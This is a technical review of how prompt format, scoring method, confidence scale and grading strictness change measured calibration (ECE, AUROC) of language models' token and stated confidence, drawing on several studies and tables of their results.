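| Measure | Bare question | "Answer:" | "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 14.9% | 18.5% | 73.2% |
| ECE, token confidence | 30.9 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| AUROC, token confidence | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |
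| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of token confidence is almost the same with the bare question as in the "Guess:" context because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. With the bare question, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by an average of 30.4 points, ignoring which was higher. Moving to the "Guess:" context changed that gap by an average of 28.7 points, and the change was statistically clear in 19 of the 20 combinations.

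The direction depends mostly on accuracy. Token confidence was usually too low after the bare question and always too high in the "Guess:" context. Suppose every answer had the average token confidence from the table and a stated confidence of 85%.

| Accuracy | Token ECE, bare question | Token ECE, "Guess:" | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 30% | 15 | 43 | 55 |

At 70% accuracy, stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence after the bare question but worse in the "Guess:" context. At 30%, token confidence is better calibrated in both contexts, by 40 points after the bare question and by 12 in the "Guess:" context. The real results follow this pattern. Token confidence was better calibrated in the "Guess:" context than after the bare question in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

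For the same reason, the comparison also depends on how strictly the evaluator grades answers. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, excluding TruthfulQA, where almost no answer matched exactly. After the bare question, the stricter grading moved the ECE gap by 18.1 points in favor of token confidence, because accuracy fell closer to the low token confidence and further from the high stated confidence. In the "Guess:" context, the gap moved by only 0.5 points, because both kinds of confidence were already too high and their calibration errors grew by about the same amount.

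### Why rescaling cannot explain the change

Token confidence is higher in the "Guess:" context, and it also ranks the answers better. AUROC, which depends only on this ranking, rose in all 20 combinations even though the answers and labels were fixed.

Suppose that a right answer has 10% confidence and a wrong one 20% after the bare question, and that they have 90% and 70% in the "Guess:" context. No single increasing function can turn the first pair of values into the second. (Sharpening of the model's underlying scores could still have contributed, since it can also reorder answers.)

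On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than token confidence did after the bare question, but worse than token confidence did in the "Guess:" context. Under AUROC, the better signal changed in 13 combinations. The margin was statistically clear in eight of them and could be due to chance in the other five.

### Which part of the prompt matters?

The bare question and the "Guess:" prompt differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang combined four user prompts with two answer markers and scored the same answers in all eight versions.

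| User's turn | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean confidence, "Answer:" | Mean confidence, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| Full prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 61.2% | 73.2% |

Asking for only a short guess accounts for most of the change. With the "Answer:" marker, this request raised AUROC by 0.173, whereas moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's had lowered AUROC by 0.019. The request likely helps because an aligned model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a short answer such as "Mercury". Kim and Kang did not test this explanation.

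The effect of each edit depends on the order of the edits. Adding the probability request lowered AUROC by 0.033 with the "Answer:" marker but by only 0.002 with "Guess:". It changed the ECE gap by 3.9 and 6.0 points, respectively.

The large headline figures therefore depend on starting from a bare question. Moving from the short-guess request with "Answer:" to the "Guess:" context changes the ECE gap by 11.3 points and the AUROC gap by 0.050, and no reversal is statistically clear. But two studies can still disagree about which signal is better even if neither asks for confidence. When Kim and Kang compared the short-guess request with the question alone, both with "Answer:" in the assistant's turn, the better signal differed in four combinations under ECE and three under AUROC.

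### Does an answer score well only where the model wrote it?

The "Guess:" context has an advantage because the model chose its answer there by taking the most probable token at each step. To measure this advantage, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess request. After the bare question, the two sets had nearly equal token confidence, at 14.9% and 15.7%. In the "Guess:" context, token confidence was 73.2% for the answers written there and 54.5% for the others.

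This advantage explains only part of the result. For the second set of answers, AUROC rose from 0.573 after the bare question to 0.730 in the "Guess:" context, although neither prompt had produced those answers. It was highest, at 0.775, in the prompt that had. An evaluator who wants to know how well token confidence ranks a model's own answers should therefore measure it in the prompt the model answered.

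A worse mismatch arises if the evaluator measures token confidence on the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's. In the "Guess:" context, this lowered mean token confidence to 27.3% and moved the ECE gap by 22.4 points. The resulting figure doesn't describe either answer's calibration, because it compares confidence in the reference answer with the correctness of the model's answer.

### Larger models, base models and multiple choice

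The shift persisted in larger models and when the prompt asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0.0 to 1.0. The table gives the average size of the change between the bare question and the "Guess:" context.

| Test | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap | Token AUROC rose in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 28.7 | 0.189 | 20 of 20 |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 27.4 | 0.210 | 20 of 20 |
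| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.4 | 0.269 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35.9 | 0.295 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.7 | 0.288 | 4 of 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 30.6 | 0.202 | 4 of 4 |
| Base models | 14.0 | 0.137 | 9 of 20 |

The base models' results are hard to interpret. These models often ignored the requested layout, so Kim and Kang could use only 12% of the answers from Ministral 3 8B and 16% of those from Llama 3 8B, compared with 97% from Qwen 3.5 9B. The usable answers may not be typical, and small samples make it harder to detect a change. Three of the five base models also have no chat template, so they received plain text.

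In a multiple-choice version of SciQ and MMLU, ECE changed by at most 5.7 points for four of the five models. For Qwen 3.5 9B, it changed by 34.3 points on SciQ and 14.8 on MMLU. The AUROC gap changed by 0.043 on average, and never enough to reverse which signal was better. Under ECE, one reversal was statistically clear.

Multiple choice may not be the only reason these changes are smaller. The plain prompt in this version already asked for a single letter, so it resembles the short-guess request more than the bare question. Still, the changes of nearly 30 points come from short written answers, so they are a poor guide to tests that use the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

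### Why a correction does not carry over

Developers often correct a model's confidence by fitting a curve from confidence to observed accuracy on answers with known labels, then applying it to new answers. Kim and Kang fitted such curves in one context and applied them to the token confidence of the same answers in the other. They used isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped one.

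The transferred curve had a worse Brier score than one fitted in the context where it was applied in all 20 combinations, with both methods and in both directions. With isotonic regression, the Brier score after the bare question rose from 0.196 with its own curve to about 0.32 with the curve from the "Guess:" context. In the "Guess:" context, it rose from 0.170 to about 0.32 with the bare-question curve. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

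One cause is that confidence levels differ between the two contexts. A token confidence of 66% is unusually high after a bare question, so a curve fitted there may convert it to near certainty that the answer is right. In the "Guess:" context, wrong answers had an average confidence of 66%. The new context also changes how answers rank by confidence, and no curve can restore the original ranking.

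The same problem affects any fixed threshold. If software sends an answer to a human whenever token confidence is below 50%, changing the prompt could make it send nearly every answer or very few.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Before Kim and Kang's experiment, researchers disagreed about which kind of confidence to trust. Tian and colleagues concluded that aligned models' stated confidence is usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) concluded that the probabilities are generally more accurate.

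Tian and colleagues tested five aligned models on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Many of these models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and estimated the probability of the most common answer from its share of the replies. The table shows ECE averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
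|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.2 | 23.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-4 | 24.7 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Claude 1 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude 2 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 27.4 | 21.8 | 13.5 |

With one guess, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. In the last column, the model had to give four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. For every model, asking for four guesses changed the average more than switching from samples to stated confidence did.

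Another choice of format could reverse the result. When ChatGPT gave its guess first and its confidence in a later turn, the ECE of its stated confidence on SciQ rose from 23.4 to 34.0 points, above the 25.6 for confidence estimated from samples. The advantage of stated confidence therefore depends partly on how Tian and colleagues asked for it.

Ni and colleagues tested four aligned models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Their prompt asked for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain", and ended in "Answer:". They measured token probabilities with the same prompt. They used a threshold to turn token confidence into a yes-or-no judgement, then counted how often that judgement matched whether the answer was correct. They did not calculate ECE.

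They chose the threshold that worked best on 20% of the questions but did not adjust the stated judgements. This matters because the models were usually wrong. The last column of the next table shows how often calling every answer uncertain would have been right.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated judgement correct | Token judgement correct | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.57% | 45.12% | 72.54% | 70.43% |
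| Mistral 7B | 29.85% | 62.60% | 71.85% | 70.15% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 40.21% | 51.82% | 65.51% | 59.79% |
| ChatGPT | 42.29% | 52.52% | 67.41% | 57.71% |

For Llama 2 and Mistral, token confidence did only about two points better than this constant rule, so most of its advantage over stated confidence could come from the threshold. For ChatGPT, token confidence did add information, especially on questions about the parents of celebrities. There the token judgement was correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the stated judgement and 57.8% for a rule that called every answer certain. Ni and colleagues also measured how well each signal tracked correctness without a threshold. Token confidence again generally did better, but stated confidence was a choice between two words, which cannot rank answers as finely as a probability can.

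The two studies used different questions, confidence requests and measures, and mostly different models, and only one used token probabilities. Kim and Kang's experiment therefore cannot show which difference caused the disagreement, but it shows that the scoring context alone could be enough to cause it. In the 12 studies that Kim and Kang reviewed, nine of the 15 methods scored the answer's probability in a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six in one that did.

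### The wording of the request

The way an evaluator asks for confidence also changes what the model states. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared 17 requests for confidence on 11 aligned models and ten datasets. Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence to be well calibrated while Miao Xiong and colleagues had found it to be poorly calibrated. When they tested both groups' basic prompts on the same models and questions, Tian's gave better calibration, particularly for the larger models.

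The prompts look similar. Tian et al. ask for a "best guess" and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. Xiong et al. ask for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explain in the prompt that confidence means how likely the answer is to be true.

Yang and colleagues found that the best way to ask for confidence depends on the model's size. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a confidence score helped most. More elaborate requests, such as those with solved examples or several ranked guesses, made these models' stated confidence less reliable.

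For larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, a combined prompt worked best, with an average ECE of about 7 points. The prompt asked for a best guess and a probability, told the model to consider sources of uncertainty such as task difficulty, and included five examples. A study that tested only small models could therefore recommend a prompt that works poorly for large ones, and vice versa.

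A model may copy the confidence values in the prompt's examples. Gemma 1.1 2B, the smallest model, did this often. Yang and colleagues discarded any reply whose confidence matched one of the examples. They also left Gemma 1.1 2B out of their analysis because its stated confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

Tian and colleagues also asked models to express confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They assigned each phrase a probability, taken either from a survey of how people interpret it or from the model's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase. For Llama 2 70B on TruthfulQA, ECE was 37.6 points with the survey values and 4.7 with the values fitted to accuracy. Because the fitted values depend on labelled answers, they act as a correction, and the lower ECE does not show that the model chose its phrases well.

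### The response scale

Even when a prompt's wording is fixed, researchers still have to choose a confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six recent models for their confidence as a whole number and changed only the lowest and highest permitted values. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Before calculating ECE, they converted every reply to a value between 0 and 1, so 15 on a scale from 0 to 20 became 0.75.

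On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Those replies alone would contribute about 14 points to its ECE of 15.

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
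| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 19 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 24 |

Every model had its lowest ECE on the 0 to 20 scale, where it was 2 to 4 points lower than on the 0 to 100 scale. Accuracy varied by less than one point across the five scales that start at 0, so better answers cannot explain the difference.

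Part of the difference comes from the table's equal-width bins, which work badly when most replies fall on two or three numbers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the shorter scale lowered ECE by 2.8 points with equal-width bins but by only 0.3 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, the reductions were 3.3 and 0.3 points.

Dai and Wang also found that, relative to the models' performance on the task, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on the shorter scale. On their measure, where 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information, seven models averaged 0.82 on the scale from 0 to 20 and 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 100.

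Raising the lowest value on the scale to 60 increased ECE by 4 to 8 points compared with a scale of 0 to 100. Although the prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all, the models' replies clustered near the top of the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of replies were multiples of five, which make up only 19% of the permitted numbers. Up to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. Software cannot use such replies, and how to handle them is a separate problem.

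### The answer that the model rates

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang placed an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. When they supplied the model's own answer, its average confidence changed by at most 2.2 points, so the procedure itself had little effect.

TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. When the dataset's main form differed from the first alternative, the models stated 15.2 points more confidence in the main form, although both were correct. The main form was also closer to how the models write, matching 77% of their own correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative.

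This effect of wording was larger than the effect of correctness. Across all four datasets, the models stated only 5.6 points more confidence in the reference answer than in a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They stated equal confidence in both answers in 46% of pairs and more confidence in the wrong one in 22%. On TriviaQA, when Kim and Kang used the first alternative as the correct answer, the models stated 1.9 points more confidence in the wrong answer on average.

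The models still gave low confidence to obviously unsuitable answers. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question, average confidence was 18.3%, compared with 76.1% when they supplied another model's wrong answer. These averages come from different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

When a model had answered a question wrongly, it stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's, and about as much as in the correct answer. The prompt never said who wrote an answer, and every answer appeared in the assistant's turn, so the difference between speakers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested cannot explain this preference. The model may find its own answer more plausible, which would also explain why it gave that answer.

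## How large is the variation when many formats are tested together?

When researchers compare very different prompt styles, a single model's ECE can change by more than 20 points. When they only reword the instruction and the answer stays the same, confidence in that answer usually changes by a few points. Some of the largest reported effects come from software that misreads the model's reply.

### Four prompt styles

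Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 aligned models with four prompts on four sets of open-ended questions. One prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct, another for the guess alone, and a third for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The fourth prompt gave six solved examples as earlier turns of the conversation.

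The table averages the results of the five largest models on Natural Questions. The answer probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. The trained estimator is a small separate model that learned to predict whether an answer is correct. Ranking is measured by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC, but higher is again better.

| Prompt | ECE, answer probability | Ranking, answer probability | ECE, trained estimator |
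|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and probability | 43.5 | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| Guess only | 42.2 | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.3 | 0.63 | 6.4 |
| Solved examples | 26.6 | 0.60 | 10.2 |

Solved examples gave the lowest ECE in all five models when confidence came from the answer probability, but the highest in all five when it came from the trained estimator. For the answer probability, the gap between the best and worst prompt averaged 17.5 points, ranging from 12.2 for Llama 3 70B to 26.3 for Qwen 2 72B. Solved examples gave the best result most often across all of Xia and colleagues' methods and measures, but the best style depends on the source of the confidence score.

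Solved examples also made the answer probability worse at ranking answers. Length may explain both effects, since Xia and colleagues describe the answers that followed solved examples as longer. Longer answers would lower an overconfident model's answer probabilities without making them more informative. Accuracy also rose most with solved examples, which further narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The experiment cannot separate these causes because the answers changed with the prompt, unlike in Kim and Kang's rescoring of fixed answers.

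The paper describes its ECE as an average of squared gaps, but some of its values are higher than the Brier score for the same answers, which is impossible with squared gaps. The reported values appear to be ordinary ECE.

### Five variants on small models

Karmakar and Chatterjee gave ten aligned models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, the same 500 questions from each of five tests. Every question appeared in five variants. For the multiple-choice tests, these were:

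| Variant | Instruction | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Answer the question with only a letter | "Answer:" |
| Reordered | Choose from a list of labels, given before the question | "Correct answer letter:" |
| Solved examples | Choose the correct answer, followed by three examples | "Answer:" |
| Reasoning | Think step by step and put the letter on the last line | "Reasoning and answer:" |
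| No instruction | None | "The answer is:" |

The paper reports the range of accuracy across the variants but not the range of ECE. The next table shows the accuracy gap between each model's best and worst variants, excluding the reasoning variant. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive; in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another; and in AG News, what a news story is about. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options.

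| Test | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.8 points | 28.3 points | 91.6 points | +0.26 |
| MNLI | 0.8 points | 18.9 points | 53.8 points | +0.47 |
| AG News | 23.6 points | 46.0 points | 75.4 points | −0.24 |
| ARC Challenge | 4.6 points | 9.8 points | 56.8 points | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.4 points | 10.8 points | 26.0 points | +0.30 |

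One model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that learned to reason from DeepSeek R1, has the largest gap in every row. Its gap of 91.6 points on SST-2 means its accuracy with one variant was at most 8.4%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the scorer probably failed to find the model's answers.

These accuracy gaps can't be converted into changes in ECE, because confidence may have changed too. Switching between raw and normalised token confidence changed ECE by 14.9 points on average, with a median of 6.5. The average change was 8.5 points with the reordered prompt and 24.7 with solved examples. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on SST-2, where ECE was 89.1 points with raw probabilities and 6.6 with normalised ones. Because the effect depends on the prompt variant, two researchers who run the same prompts on the same models but compute confidence differently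 could disagree about how much the format matters.

### When the scorer misreads the answer

On ARC Challenge, the default scorer missed most answers that came after reasoning. Accuracy was 72% to 88% lower than the average of the other variants, and all five models in this comparison scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Karmakar and Chatterjee repaired the scores in two ways without changing the reasoning. In one, a program searched the text for phrases such as "Final answer". In the other, they added "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and let the model choose only A, B, C or D.

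| Model | Other variants | Reasoning, original scorer | Reasoning, text search | Reasoning, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Average | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

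With the forced letter, an apparent loss of 65 points became a gain of about one point. The text search still scored Qwen 2.5 7B almost 19 points too low, because it picked up the wrong letter when some replies repeated a letter many times or ran into the length limit. So even a better scorer can create a false difference between models or formats.

Such errors affect calibration because ECE compares confidence with the recorded accuracy. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% right. Its ECE is zero, but if the scorer credits only 14% of the answers, the reported ECE is 66 points. Even after the accuracy is corrected, the measurement can be wrong if the evaluator reads token confidence at the first token of the reply. That probability reflects the model's preference before it has reasoned, which may differ from its confidence in the final answer.

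### When the stated confidence cannot be read

In the same audit, each model was asked for its confidence, as a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0, after it had answered. This request was identical in all variants, so only the earlier question and answer differed. The table shows how often the software could extract a number from Mistral 7B's replies.

| Test | Baseline | Reordered | Solved examples | No instruction |
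|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| MNLI | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| AG News | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 20.6% | 100.0% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination in which the software could read fewer than 80% of the replies. With the baseline prompt on SST-2, only one of 500 replies contained a readable number. Without the exclusion, an ECE calculated from that one reply could have been compared with the others as if it described all 500. Even when more replies are readable, they may not be representative, for example because the model gives a number more often when the question is easy.

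Mistral's failure depended partly on the prompt format. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the readable share from 0.2% to 32.4% on SST-2 and from 20.6% to 77.6% on ARC Challenge. All five baseline combinations still stayed below 80%.

### Causal judgments and an ambiguous request

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* tested 12 models with five prompt styles on six sets of variables with known causal links, and found no consistently best style. The styles were variable names only, names with definitions, a request for reasoning, five solved examples, and examples combined with reasoning. The paper's calibration measure averages squared gaps, so its values are not comparable with the ECE figures from other studies.

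The prompts also differed in a way that makes the effect of style hard to interpret. Three of them asked for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B", but the evaluation treated the number as confidence in the model's yes-or-no answer. The reply "No, 5%" may mean that a causal link is very unlikely, but the evaluation would record it as 5% confidence in "No". This could explain why stated confidence ranked answers worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones.

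The reasoning prompt used the word "Confidence" without the ambiguous words. The improvement the study reports with this prompt for a small Gemma 4 model may come from the clearer wording rather than from reasoning. The prompt listed the answer and confidence before the reasoning, so the model could state both before working through the question. Solved examples such as "No, 90%" would also have shown the model which meaning the researchers intended.

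The study took the majority answer over the five prompts and used the share of prompts that gave that answer as the confidence. For the larger models, this measure had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for token confidence. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1.0, so some disagreement came from chance, but disagreement from either chance or the prompts can reveal an uncertain answer.

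The difference was not statistically significant, but with six datasets, even an advantage on every dataset could not have reached significance. The lowest possible p-value for a single comparison is 0.031, and correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.19, which is also the lowest corrected value in the paper.

### Evidence that rewording changes little

Some conclusions change little when the wording changes. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that all five models they examined in detail stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. In four of them, this overconfidence was between 61 and 78 points whether the prompt asked for confidence as a decimal or a percentage, and switching from decimals to percentages changed it by at most 9.2 points. In the fifth, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 60 to 32 points, but the second figure comes from a single variant because the others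 had too many unreadable replies.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence in the same answer changes when only the instruction does. They asked each question with ten similar instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they kept the prompts that led to an answer with the same meaning as the answer to the default prompt. They then calculated the standard deviation of the confidence over those prompts, averaged it over all questions, and subtracted the result from 1:

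$$\text{Robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation for question $i$. A score of 1 means that confidence never changed. The lowest possible score is 0.5 rather than 0, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5.

Averaged over the models, the answer probability scored 0.94 or 0.95 on each of four datasets, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 5 or 6 points. P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95. The least robust method was a classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the last token of the answer, which scored between 0.86 and 0.92.

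Stated confidence was more robust, with an average score of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the instruction for answering. This rewording changed neither the request for confidence nor the meaning of the answer, so there was little reason to expect a different number. When they varied the request for confidence in seven ways, the score fell to 0.913. The variants used different numerical scales, replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or asked for phrases such as "almost certain". The two scores correspond to average standard deviations of 1.4 and 8.7 points.

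### What the robustness score can hide

A robustness score doesn't show whether the changes go in the same direction. Suppose one prompt raises confidence by 10 points in half the answers and lowers it by 10 in the other half. Mean confidence stays the same, and ECE may hardly change if the increases and decreases fall evenly within each bin. If the prompt instead raises confidence by 10 points in every answer, the ECE of an overconfident model rises by 10 points. The robustness score is the same in both cases because the standard deviations are the same.

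The table shows three different patterns that would produce the published scores for stated confidence, assuming that every prompt counts for every question.

| Pattern | Score of 0.986, ten prompts | Score of 0.913, seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt shifts every answer in the same direction | by 4.7 points | by 24.9 points |
| Five of ten, or three of seven, prompts shift every answer in the same direction | by 2.8 points | by 17.6 points |
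| Those prompts move some answers from 0% to 100%, and the rest stay constant | 2.8% of answers | 17.6% of answers |

A score above 0.9 can thus occur even if one request for confidence changes ECE by almost 25 points, and the score alone doesn't show whether this happened. To find a shared shift, a study must also report mean confidence or ECE for each prompt.

Confidence in an individual answer can change far more than the average suggests. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model correctly answered "titanium" to a trivia question with all ten instructions, but stated 100% confidence with five of them and 0% with the other five. The P(True) of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model split the same way for another correct answer, "anode". These cases are not typical. Xia and colleagues report a robustness of 0.5 for both, which is the lowest possible score and far below these methods' averages.

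The score also leaves out prompts that change the answer. On average, the researchers kept 88% of the prompts on TriviaQA but 64% on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects. Changes in accuracy can alter ECE even if confidence in the remaining answers does not change.

Stable confidence can still be badly calibrated. On PopQA, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but an ECE of 61 points. Across methods and models, robustness correlated only weakly with ECE (−0.10).

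### Is sensitivity to format overstated?

The view that language models are highly sensitive to format comes mainly from accuracy tests. As Karmakar and Chatterjee recount, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that superficial formatting changes can produce large differences in accuracy. Later studies tested more changes at once. For *DOVE* (2025), Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected model predictions for benchmark questions while varying the delimiters, option labels, instructions and other prompt details.

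Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the evaluation. In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, Li (2026) warns that studies of prompt variation can mix real model errors with errors caused by rewordings that change the question or by mistakes in extracting answers. A search for the worst prompt can also exaggerate the problem if one model or method gets more attempts than another, since more attempts make an extreme result more likely. Li therefore proposes fixing the number of attempts and auditing each wrong answer before counting it as a model error.

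The scoring failure on ARC Challenge supports this warning, as does Seleznyov and colleagues' finding that accuracy varied far less when they compared option probabilities instead of written answers. But correcting the scorer doesn't remove every format effect. *Mind the Gap* found changes in token confidence without extracting an answer from free text, as did Kim and Kang's rescoring. The case for small variation is strongest for similar instructions that leave the answer unchanged, and much weaker for changes in the answer format or the request for confidence.

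### Do larger models vary less?

Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's stability. None of the five correlations between model size and accuracy gap in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation had to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the audit could have missed a moderate relationship.

The same model can also be sensitive to format on one test and stable on another. Mistral 7B had the second-largest gap on SST-2, at 50.0 points, but the smallest on MMLU-Pro, at 1.4 points. A small gap can mean that a model does equally badly in every format, and Mistral answered only about 28% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

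*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) likewise found that larger models were not necessarily more robust to rewording and that the effect of size depended on the task. Changing words affected models more than rearranging sentences did, and small changes were enough to alter the models' ranking.

Xia and colleagues tested 11 models and found that confidence was slightly more robust to prompt format in larger models, though the trend varied with the model family and the confidence method. The trend was clearest for stated confidence, where larger models gave more consistent values when the scale or key term in the request changed. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had more difficulty, especially when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list.

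The number of prompts needed to measure a model reliably also varies between models on the same test and between tests for the same model. *ReliableEval* (2025) found this by repeatedly sampling prompts with the same meaning and checking how quickly average accuracy settled. Five variants may therefore be enough for one comparison but too few for another.

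## Why do studies disagree about whether alignment harms calibration?

Most studies find that alignment makes a model's token confidence too high on multiple-choice questions. They disagree about how much alignment harms calibration and whether there are exceptions, partly because they score answers differently and often give base and aligned models different prompts. For Llama 3.1, one space before the answer letter can change whether the base or aligned version has the lower ECE.

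### The first reports

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labeled the options with letters and asked for a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, so the base models' good calibration depended on the format of the question.

They also tested a model aligned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Its confidence was poorly calibrated, but dividing all its scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed the problem. Dividing by this number, called the temperature, reverses sharpening without changing the model's answers.

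OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an ECE of 0.7 points for the base model and 7.4 points for the aligned model on part of MMLU. Both figures count all four answer options. Counting only the chosen option can double the ECE of an overconfident model, so a study that does this could report about 15 points for the aligned model. The published chart does not show the prompts, so part of the increase from 0.7 to 7.4 points could come from a change in prompt format.

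### Six later studies and their formats

Later researchers worked mostly with open models, whose token probabilities they could read. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained a base model themselves and measured its calibration at each stage. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared existing base and aligned models. The effect of the scoring method is the subject of a short paper by Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*

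*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) dropped the lettered options and sampled open-ended answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) focused mainly on repairing aligned models' calibration, but also measured how much alignment had harmed it.

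| Study | Prompt | Source of confidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Instruction and five solved examples | Answer letter | Instruction tuning raised ECE, and RLHF added little |
| He and colleagues | Zero or five solved examples | Answer letter, as a share of all tokens | Every aligned model had a higher average ECE |
| Oh and Hwang | No solved examples | Answer letter or full text of the option | ECE fell in some cases, but letters and a stricter measure showed harm in all |
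| Luo and colleagues | Multiple-choice question | Answer letter | Aligned models from four families were overconfident |
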